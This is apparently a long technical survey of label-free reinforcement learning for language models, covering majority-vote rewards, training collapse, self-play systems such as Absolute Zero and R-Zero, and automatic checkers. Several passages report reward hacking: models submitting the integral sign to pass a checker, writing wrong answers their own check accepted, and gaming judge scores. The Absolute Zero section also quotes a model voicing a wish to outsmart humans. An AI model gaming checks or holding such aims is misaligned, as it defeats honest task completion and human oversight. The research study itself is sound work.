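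A model that learns only from its own votes can end up more accurate than its initial vote. On the AMC problems, the small model's average accuracy on a single answer ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial vote over 16 answers. The software takes a new vote at every step, so the labels get better as the model does. When Zuo and colleagues deliberately cheated by training the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 with the true answers, the learning curve was only slightly better than with votes.

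### What a wrong vote does

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 7, and eight rollouts end in 5, 5, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. The vote goes to 5. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.58 | +2.65 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 9 | 5 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

Although the vote is wrong, five of the eight rollouts get a reward of 0, as they would with the true label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why training works on AIME, where the model usually votes for a wrong answer. Early in training, 92% of the rewards were correct, even though only 37% of the votes were. The base model's most common answer appeared in only 16.6% of its rollouts, so most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and correctly got a reward of 0.

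The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the untrained model answered only 12.9% of AIME questions correctly. A rule that gave every rollout 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the toy problem, the three mistaken rewards also fall on the rollouts that affect the update most. The advantages from the vote and those from the true label have a correlation of −0.22, so the update does slightly more harm than good. This correlation is negative whenever the vote is wrong and some rollout is right, so lucky hits can limit the damage from a wrong vote but can't make it useful. If no rollout is right, the true label would produce no update, but the vote would still make 5 more likely.

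*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation, that a problem's own label hardly affects what the model learns about that problem. GRPO adds up the gradients from every problem in a batch and makes one update to the shared parameters. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of a run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems. By a first-order estimate, the batch's update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

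This works only if the wrong votes don't all push the model in the same direction. If the errors on $B$ problems point in unrelated directions, their sum grows like $\sqrt{B}$, while the part of the correct signal that the problems share grows like $B$. A large enough batch then makes the errors small relative to the signal, however many there are. Errors that share a direction also grow like $B$, so a larger batch doesn't reduce their relative size.

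Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways and compared each resulting update with the correct one. They measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when both point in the same direction, and corrected it for the noise of a finite batch. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses got the wrong reward, cut it to 0.29. With 31% flipped by the rule, it was −0.13. Using the majority vote as the reward gave a cosine of 0.997. Intuitor, which rewards confidence, gave 0.90, because confidence favours the same kind of response on every problem. Correcting Intuitor for response length raised its cosine to 0.97 on this model, but the corrected version reached only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models.

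Training on votes updated the model in the right direction but did not match the results of training on true labels, even over 20 steps. On MATH-500, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes had mostly raised the accuracy of single answers towards what a vote could already achieve. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps accumulated a little faster than a random walk would, so the errors were not entirely unrelated, which matters more in a long run.

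### Collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO team's 17,000 problems, once with true labels and once with majority votes. At first, the model trained on votes scored as well as or better than the one trained on labels on two years of AIME and on AMC 2023. The runs then diverged as the vote-trained model collapsed, meaning that its majority-vote reward kept rising while its test scores and the share of its rewards that agreed with the true labels fell.

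For both the majority-vote reward and the four confidence rewards, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways, which mostly follow from their formulas:

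- The probability reward made responses too short. It multiplies one probability per token, so at 0.9 per token a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.
- The two entropy rewards made the model repeat itself. They average over the response, and repeated text is very predictable, so padding raises the average.
- Self-certainty and the majority vote got worse most slowly, and neither collapsed within the first pass through the data. The vote looks only at final answers, so the model can't earn more by changing the length or the wording.

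A later experiment suggests that wrong votes cause most of the decline. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 base models on majority votes. Scores rose and then fell as before, and the votes became less accurate before the scores fell. When they repeated the runs but used the true answers to drop every problem whose vote was wrong, performance held steady. This is consistent with the result from Wilson and colleagues, who followed the model for only 20 steps. Wrong votes may cancel within a batch and still do damage when the same problems are repeated. Training on each vote also makes the winning answer more common, and He and colleagues prove that if the winner never changes, the model ends up giving that answer every time. Once all eight rollouts answer 5, the model can't learn anything more from that problem, even with a true label.

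### Small training sets

Training is much more stable with fewer problems. He et al. trained the same model on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Repetition alone can't explain the collapse, because the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and most of those in the largest set only once.

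Their explanation is that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. By the end of training, the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A simpler possible reason is that training in effect stopped, because the vote on the 32 problems quickly became almost unanimous. Either way, the runs on small sets lasted only 600 steps, fewer than the 1,000 that the best settings survived on the full set, so training on small sets may just collapse later.

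This helps explain why training on test questions worked, since benchmarks are small. Training on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 also stayed stable and raised scores on AIME 2024 too.

He and colleagues then picked 32 problems on which the model was confidently wrong, meaning that more than 40% of its 64 sampled answers to each problem were the same wrong answer. In the first steps of training, the model's most common answer was sometimes right on one or two of the 32 problems, but after step 100 it was wrong on all of them. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

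The model can't have learned any correct answers from these votes. It may only have learned to finish its solutions and box its answers, and Qwen models can improve even when trained on random rewards. So an early gain from majority voting isn't evidence that the votes were right.

### One problem at a time

To see what happens on individual problems, He and colleagues picked 25 at random from MATH500 and trained a fresh copy of the model on each for 100 epochs, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward instead of a vote. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most probable token, stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident in it. In two runs the answer went from wrong to right, and in one it went from right to wrong.

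Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself shifts probability towards answers it already favours, which is called sharpening. The outcome depended on whether the most confident rollout, which earned the highest reward, was usually correct. In the two runs that ended well, it usually was, even though the greedy answer was wrong at the start.

Next they trained on six problems where the most confident rollout was usually wrong, again one at a time. They tested each model on two other problems, and the answers to both went from wrong to right. He and colleagues take this as a sign that sharpening on one problem can help with another even when it reinforces a mistake on the first. The evidence is weak, though, because the same two test problems had also gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs. The model was already close to answering them correctly, and almost any increase in confidence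 might have been enough.

### Collapse as a measurement

Some models collapse much sooner than others when trained on majority votes. The base model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did not collapse during the run, and more than 80% of its rewards stayed correct.

He and colleagues use this to test how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which the share of correct rewards falls below 1%. For seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, they compared this step with the improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass of training with true labels. Models that collapsed later gained more. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, which is the usual way to estimate untapped ability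 without training.

With settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with labels. The step counts fall into two groups, so the test may do little more than separate good candidates from bad ones, but that could be all a developer needs when choosing a base model. He and colleagues define collapse by the share of correct rewards, which can't be computed without the true answers, so the test as they define it needs labels, although they say it doesn't. A developer without labels would have to find another sign of collapse.

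### Votes from another model

A remedy for collapse should keep training stable for longer than the method it replaces. The most stable majority-vote runs lasted about four passes through the data, so shorter tests can't show whether a remedy prevents collapse or only delays it.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models at once and rewards each for matching the other's majority vote. The paper analyses a simplified case in which all wrong answers to a problem are treated as the same answer. In this case, a model that learns from its own votes ends up always right on the problem if its initial chance of being right, $p$, is above one half, and always wrong if it is below. When two models with initial chances $p_A$ and $p_B$ exchange votes, both end up always right if $p_A + p_B > 1$ and always wrong if the sum is below 1. For example, a model that starts at 0.2 would end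 up always wrong if it trained alone, but always right if it exchanged votes with a model that starts at 0.9.

Yang and colleagues emphasise these rescues, but their theorem also implies that a partner can lead a model to the wrong answer. A model that starts at 0.6 would reach the right answer alone, but with a partner at 0.2 both end up wrong. The exchange helps if the better model on each problem tends to be well above one half and the two models are good at different problems. Models from different families differ more in which problems they get right. Before training, exactly one of the two was right on 29% to 31% of problems for pairs from different families, compared with 19% to 25% for pairs from the same family or two copies of one model.

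The table gives averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. Yang and colleagues trained each Qwen model together with the Llama model listed below it, and gave one of the two a copy of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded.

| Model | Before | Own votes | Partner's votes | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
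| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The leads over true labels are 0.4 to 1.9 points, too small to safely count as more than ties. The evidence on stability is stronger. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed during the run when trained on its own votes, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined steadily. Both avoided this when trained on each other's votes, and finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than with their own. But the runs made only two passes through part of the 12,500-problem MATH dataset, which at 128 problems per step is at most about 200 steps. By the end, the two models' votes agreed on 60% of problems, compared with 80% for pairs from the same family. If agreement keeps rising in a longer run, a partner's vote will become increasingly like the model's own.

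A stronger model may also benefit less from a partner. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested the idea with a simpler kind of training, in which the model learns to imitate its own solutions that match the chosen answer. The paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.5 points on MATH-500 when other models chose the answer and 9.0 points when the model's own vote did.

### Finer signals

A majority vote uses only the final answer of each rollout. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links a model's rollouts in a graph, with stronger links between those that share an answer, reason in similar ways and have high confidence. It then looks for the most tightly connected cluster and gives each rollout a graded reward instead of the 1 or 0 a vote would give. A correct answer can win this way even if it is in the minority. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was 21.7 points,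 compared with 20.4 for the majority vote, and training reached the vote's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps, so the method mainly speeds up training. The reward still comes entirely from the model being trained, so there is no obvious reason it would avoid collapse in a long run.

Voting is no use for an essay or a piece of advice, which has no final answer to count. For such tasks, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, have a second model, the verifier, read each response and reward every token by how likely the verifier thought it:

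$$r_t = \log \pi_V(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_V$ is the verifier's probability and $s_t$ the text so far. This is close to on-policy distillation, whose advantage was $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$. The second term is missing here. In distillation it lowers the score of tokens that the student already overuses, so without it the student has more reason to settle on a few phrases that the verifier finds predictable.

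Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on general instructions, with a larger Gemma model from Google as the verifier. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared responses to 805 prompts. The trained Qwen2.5-0.5B beat its untrained version 71.4% of the time. Models that were already instruction-tuned improved far less, winning 52.5% and 53.3% of comparisons with their earlier versions. A small OLMo model won 44.0% of comparisons with a version of itself trained on preference data, a modest loss that Gorbett and Shirazi describe as a match.

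In a separate test with several verifiers, a model trained with a randomly initialised verifier still won 55.8% of comparisons with its untrained version. Real verifiers produced win rates of 59.2% to 70.0%, so part of the gain does not come from the verifier's knowledge. The paper also reports large wins over RENT, but its limitations section says RENT was not run, so that comparison is hard to rely on. The experiments showed no drift towards the verifier's style, but they did not include long training, when drift would be most likely to appear.

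### Buying some of the labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues give up on doing without labels altogether. Their method, CARE, buys true answers for 20% of the problems in each batch and tries to pick the ones where a label would change the most. They measure that change as the distance between the advantages from the true label, $A$, and those from the vote, $\hat A$:

$$\lVert A - \hat A \rVert_2$$

In the toy problem, the rollouts answer 5, 5, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and the correct answer is 7. The distance is 4.4, but it would be 2.8 if no rollout had reached 7, and zero if the vote had been right. A label is therefore most useful when some rollouts reach the right answer but more of them agree on a wrong one.

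Computing this distance requires the true label, so CARE estimates it. Two small classifiers use the model's internal state, the lengths of its responses and how its answers split. The first picks out the problems whose votes are most likely to be right, and CARE uses those votes as labels. The second ranks the remaining problems by estimated distance. CARE gets true labels for the top ones and drops the rest. On the two larger models, it used votes for 25% of each batch and true labels for 20%, leaving more than half unused.

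The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Votes only | Votes, plus 20% labels at random | CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Labelling randomly chosen examples and keeping the votes for the rest was no better than using votes alone. Training on only the randomly chosen labels did better than mixing the two, so most of the benefit may come from discarding bad votes. The difference was largest on a set of logic puzzles, where the smallest model initially got 0.8% of answers right. Votes raised that to 3.6%, CARE to 21.0% and full labels to 20.9%.

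Wang, Lu and colleagues looked for the best checkpoint of each run, which favors methods that peak early and then collapse. CARE stayed stable while most of the alternatives collapsed, but the runs made only two passes through the data, or about 540 steps. He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote runs lasted twice as long without any labels.

The saving in labels is also smaller than it sounds. Labelling a fifth of every batch over two passes through 17,398 problems takes nearly 7,000 labels, though some may be repeats. With sixteen labelled problems, Wang, Yang and colleagues got most of the improvement that their full training set gave. The comparison is rough, because their models were older and their full set had only 1,209 problems, but a developer who can get thousands of labels should at least try training on a few of them without the votes.

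## Experiments that replace labels with an automatic checker

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right even though nobody has worked out the answer beforehand. The program then supplies an external reward in place of labels, so the model can train on problems that have no answer key, including problems it made up itself.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Integrating $xe^x$ means finding a function whose derivative is $xe^x$, which takes some skill and a choice of technique. Checking a proposed answer $F$ takes only arithmetic, because $F(b) - F(a)$ must equal the area under the curve between $a$ and $b$, which a computer can estimate directly. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) trained models with a checker of this kind. It picked five random points between −10 and 10 and compared the two quantities on an interval of width 0.1 around each, allowing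 a 1% difference. Around $x = 2$, the correct answer $(x-1)e^x$ gives 1.479, which matches the area, while the wrong answer $xe^x$ gives 2.218, so the checker rejects it.

Programming has a similar gap. Writing a program that passes a set of tests may take long reasoning, but running the tests takes a moment. The gap is probably widest in formal proof. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and software checks that it does. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that Lean can check in seconds.

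He and colleagues argue that such rewards can support much longer training than votes or confidence can. A majority vote changes with the model, but Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so its verdicts are as reliable on hard proofs from strong models as on easy proofs from weak ones. The argument holds only if the check never accepts a wrong answer. Lean comes close, but many practical checks do not.

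### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter both to validate problems and to mark answers. Each problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, the input is 348 and the output is 15. The model can then practise three types of task:

- **Deduction:** given the program and 348, predict the output.
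- **Abduction:** given the program and 15, find an input that produces it. The answer 96 is as good as 348, because Python runs the program on whatever the model suggests.
- **Induction:** given some input-output pairs and a short description, write the program. Python tests it on further pairs that the model has not seen.

One model both proposes the tasks and solves them. A round of training on deduction or abduction goes like this:

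1. As proposer, the model reads a few earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. It discards the task if the program crashes, uses a banned package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise it records the output, and this becomes the label.
3. As solver, the model attempts the task several times, and Python marks the answers.
4. The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong but readable one and −1 for an unreadable one. The proposer earns a reward that depends on the solver's average success rate, $\bar r$:

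$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

5. A single update trains the model in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, where GRPO would use the average for the same problem.

Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but under their formula the reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves. The proposer receives 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts and 0.5 if it succeeds in four.

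The researchers started the loop with a single program, which returned its input unchanged. The table compares the results with those of models trained on problems supplied by people. The overall score is the mean of two averages, one across three coding benchmarks and the other across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
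| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

In the main reported comparison, the best Absolute Zero model beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points, but the two were trained from different starting models. From the same starting model, the run on 57,000 mathematics problems beat Absolute Zero by 1.8 points. Alibaba's own post-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 46.7, about the same as Absolute Zero trained from the base model. It is still remarkable that Absolute Zero roughly matched ordinary training without any problems supplied by people.

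The gains in mathematics are harder to interpret, because the model practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues point out that other code-trained models improved in mathematics by an average of only 0.65 points, compared with 10.9 and 15.2 for theirs. But four of those six models started from the Instruct version, which had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder model improved by 3.6 and 4.6 points, a fairer comparison that still favours Absolute Zero. Some of the remaining difference may come from format, since Absolute Zero penalises unreadable answers, but no ablation tested a format reward alone.

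The ablations suggest that practice with checked answers matters more than clever choice of problems. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the 7-billion-parameter base model's overall score only from 46.8 to 45.4, which preserved four fifths of the full method's gain. Training on deduction alone gave 43.3, or half of the gain.

Larger Coder models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that used human problems.

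"Zero data" here means that people supplied no problems or labels. They still supplied the Python interpreter, the three task types, the prompts, the reward formulas and a base model pretrained on human code and mathematics. The method also needs extra rollouts, because the solver must attempt each new task several times before the proposer can receive a reward for it. Nobody reviews the tasks the model practises on. Zhao and colleagues reported that their Llama model once produced a passage about wanting to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such passage is weak evidence about what a model would do, but Zhao and colleagues took it as a reason to keep some human oversight of these systems.

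### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also had a model make up its own problems, but they used the majority vote to label them. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. If $\hat p$ is the share of the Solver's ten answers that match its most common answer, the Challenger earns

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

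minus a penalty for writing problems that resemble others in the batch. The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 when nine do. After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the researchers keep those on which three to seven answers agree. The Solver then trains on these problems with the majority answer as the label, and the next round begins.

The Solver's answers can agree and still be wrong, and this reward steers the Challenger towards problems on which the vote is least reliable. Unlike Python's answers, the Solver's vote becomes less accurate as problems get harder. Huang and colleagues measured this decline on Qwen3-4B-Base by having a Google Gemini model label a sample of the problems from each round.

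| Round | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | Votes that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked earlier. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o on a different sample gave a vote accuracy of 79%, 69% and 63% over the first three rounds, so the exact level is uncertain, but both sets of labels show the same decline.

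Wrong votes don't fully explain the decline in performance. The smallest model started to get worse after its first round, when about 71% of its votes were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its votes were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own output also makes that output less varied. When they used one set of parameters for both roles, vote accuracy was lower in every round and performance fell from the second round on. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its labels come from running Python code, so a misconception shared by the two roles can't corrupt them.

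Over a short run, relying on the vote did not hurt R-Zero's results. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics by 3.5 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.0 on the 8-billion-parameter one. R-Zero had trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, which may explain the difference. R-Zero's best round scored 49.1, compared with 49.0 for ordinary training on about 12,000 labelled problems. Running R-Zero first and then the labelled training scored 51.3.

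### Self-play in 2026

Researchers have since extended this kind of self-play, in which a model sets its own problems, beyond mathematics. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information and reports that they match or beat strong supervised baselines. *LongZero* (2026) applies it to reasoning over long documents.

Several newer methods change how the system picks problems but not where the labels come from. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for problems on which several versions of the solver disagree, then labels each problem by a vote over all their answers. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) stops training the proposer, which is consistent with the small drop in performance when Absolute Zero's proposer was left untrained, but it still uses the solver's own answers as labels. Neither change removes the cause of the decline in R-Zero's label accuracy.

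Researchers also disagree about the formula for choosing problems. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's preference for problems with 50% agreement. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools on images, argues that agreement measures only how uncertain the solver is. A problem that makes the solver uncertain may not need a tool, so solving it may teach the model nothing about using one.

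### A model that checks its own arithmetic

If checking is easier than solving, a model might be able to mark its own work. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can be combined to make 54 as $(25 - 7) \times 3$. A player has to search for that expression but can check it with two arithmetic operations.

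He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt about whether the expression was correct, and its verdict served as the reward. A program could easily have checked the expressions, and one did so in a reference run, but the experiment tested whether a model's own verdict would remain reliable during training. This is strictly an intrinsic reward because the verdict comes from the model, although they present it as a case study for external rewards.

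Both models solved more validation puzzles with self-verification than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Around step 200, the model's verdicts on its own answers became less accurate, apparently because it had started to write wrong answers that passed its own check. The accuracy of the verdicts then recovered and settled above 50%, and the true success rate rose throughout.

He and colleagues interpret the recovery as resistance to reward hacking, but the checker may have been accepting nearly every answer. Such a checker becomes more accurate as more of the answers become right, even if it gets no better at checking. The verdicts must have carried some information, because the model kept improving, but an accuracy somewhere above 50% does not show that the checking was good.

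Self-verification also depended on how well the model followed instructions. It worked with only one of two verification prompts on the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, but with both on the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned model's score started above 60%, higher than the base model's final score, and rose to over 80%.

Countdown is a favourable case because answers can be checked with simple arithmetic. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 models looked for errors in their own answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, and about 45% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

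### From integrals to olympiad proofs

A reliable checker does not help if the model never solves any problems. Simonds and Yoshiyama therefore had the model write easier versions of hard problems. They collected 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve and Llama-3.2-3B could not, and kept 100 for testing. From each of the other ten, the Llama model generated about 500 variants, then simpler variants of those, up to three levels down. One chain led from $\int \frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx$ to $\int \frac{1}{x^2}\,dx$. The model often misjudged the difficulty, and about 8% of the variants were practically unsolvable, but these earned no reward and only wasted computation.

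Training on the variants raised the model's test score from 1% to 82%. When the model was trained on the ten original integrals instead, its score never rose above 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps. Both runs included a reward for format, so format can't explain the difference. The model's pass@10 before training was only 2%, so the gain wasn't simply from becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. This is some of the best evidence that a checker can take a model well beyond its starting ability, though only on one narrow skill.

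A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a 20-question student competition. For each question the model still got wrong, Simonds and Yoshiyama then generated about 800 variants and trained it for another 100 steps, which raised the score to 90%. This score is not comparable with an ordinary exam score, or with the 80% that OpenAI's o1 achieved without a checker, because a question counted as solved if any answer during those 100 steps passed the checker.

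AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, used Lean on a much larger scale. Lean can only check problems written in its own language. According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into formal ones, and AlphaProof learned to prove these by reinforcement learning. The statements needed no accompanying proofs. A mistranslated statement may not mean what its author intended, but a proof of it is still valid and useful for training. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the full method a year later.

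Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. DeepSeek had avoided neural graders when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason, but it tried one for proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It trained one language model to find faults in proofs and added a second check, called meta-verification, to catch reported faults that didn't exist. The proof-writing model earned rewards for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs got harder, DeepSeek spent more computation on verifying each one and used the results as new training labels for the verifier, with no human annotation. This approach covers far more mathematics than Lean does, but it can't guarantee that an accepted proof is correct, because a trained verifier can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof.

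### Rewards from ordinary text

Existing text can also serve as an answer key. He et al. describe a family of methods that hide the next part of a document, let the model reason about what comes next, and reward it based on how its prediction compares with the real text. Reinforcement pre-training (RPT) rewards a correct prediction of the next token. A variant called RLPT predicts longer segments.

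RLP, a related method, rewards the reasoning for how much it helps. In outline, if $c$ is the model's reasoning, $s$ the text so far and $x$ the token that really comes next, the reward is

$$r = \log p(x \mid s, c) - \log p(x \mid s)$$

Reasoning that raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.6 receives a reward of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The reward is zero if the reasoning doesn't change that probability, however confident it sounds.

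The supply of such rewards grows with the amount of text rather than the number of annotators, and the model can't change what the document contains. But a model can earn these rewards without being right, because many next words are a matter of taste and predicting a mistaken document means reproducing its mistakes. Other methods use text that already has a more definite answer. Nemotron-CrossThink, for instance, converts web questions and answers in subjects such as law and physics into multiple-choice problems that a program can mark. A survey by He and colleagues covers these methods but does not test them.

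### Where checkers fall short

Many useful tasks have no easy check. Huang and colleagues give the examples of creative writing and dialogue, where people disagree about what counts as a good answer. A scientific hypothesis may have a definite answer but need an experiment to settle it. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge model alongside the challenger and the solver. A judge can score almost anything, but its scores are subjective, and the solver can learn to raise them without giving better answers.

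A model may find a way to pass an automatic check without doing the task. In early versions of the integration experiment, models submitted the integral sign itself as the answer. The checker presumably evaluated the original integral on both sides of the comparison, so the two values matched. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers. Because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, a more capable model is more likely to find and exploit a gap in a fixed check.

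Tests for programs have gaps of this kind. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on inputs nobody tried. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens with the public tests that accompany programming problems. The tests caught 82% to 91% of the wrong programs that Qwen3 models wrote. But 20% to 26% of the programs that passed were wrong on two benchmarks, and about two thirds were wrong on the third, TACO, whose problems the models rarely solved. Most of the programs that GRPO reinforced on TACO would therefore be wrong.

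Absolute Zero largely avoids this problem in deduction and abduction, because running the program defines the right answer. Someone who wants software for a real purpose has only tests, which cover part of what the software should do.

Xu and colleagues propose a method that makes rejected answers less likely but never directly reinforces accepted ones. The penalty weakens once a rejected answer is less likely than it was under the original model. The method skips groups in which every answer failed, because they don't show which answers should become more likely instead. Across five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, it raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO with the same imperfect checks. Pass@16 may overstate the method's advantage, because a model that never learns to favour particular answers should produce more varied ones, which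 helps when only one of sixteen attempts has to succeed.

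## Theory of how much a reward can teach

A reward usually reaches the model as a single number for a whole rollout, whether it comes from a label, a vote or a program. That limits how much information it can carry and which answers it can reinforce. For majority-vote rewards, theory also predicts the outcome of training on a single problem. These limits allow large gains from very little supervision, but they restrict where those gains can have come from.

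### At most one bit per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, finding out whether one rollout was right provides, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, because the result is then no surprise. Showing the model the right answer would provide $-\log_2 p$ bits, which grows as the answer becomes less expected. Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, compares the two for an answer that is one token long.

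| Success rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong reward | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post with a short proof of the one-bit limit, shows that learning from correct solutions loses its advantage if the model has to find them by sampling instead of being given them. At a success rate of 0.1%, a correct solution provides 10 bits but takes about 1,000 rollouts to find, so each rollout still yields only about 0.01 bits.

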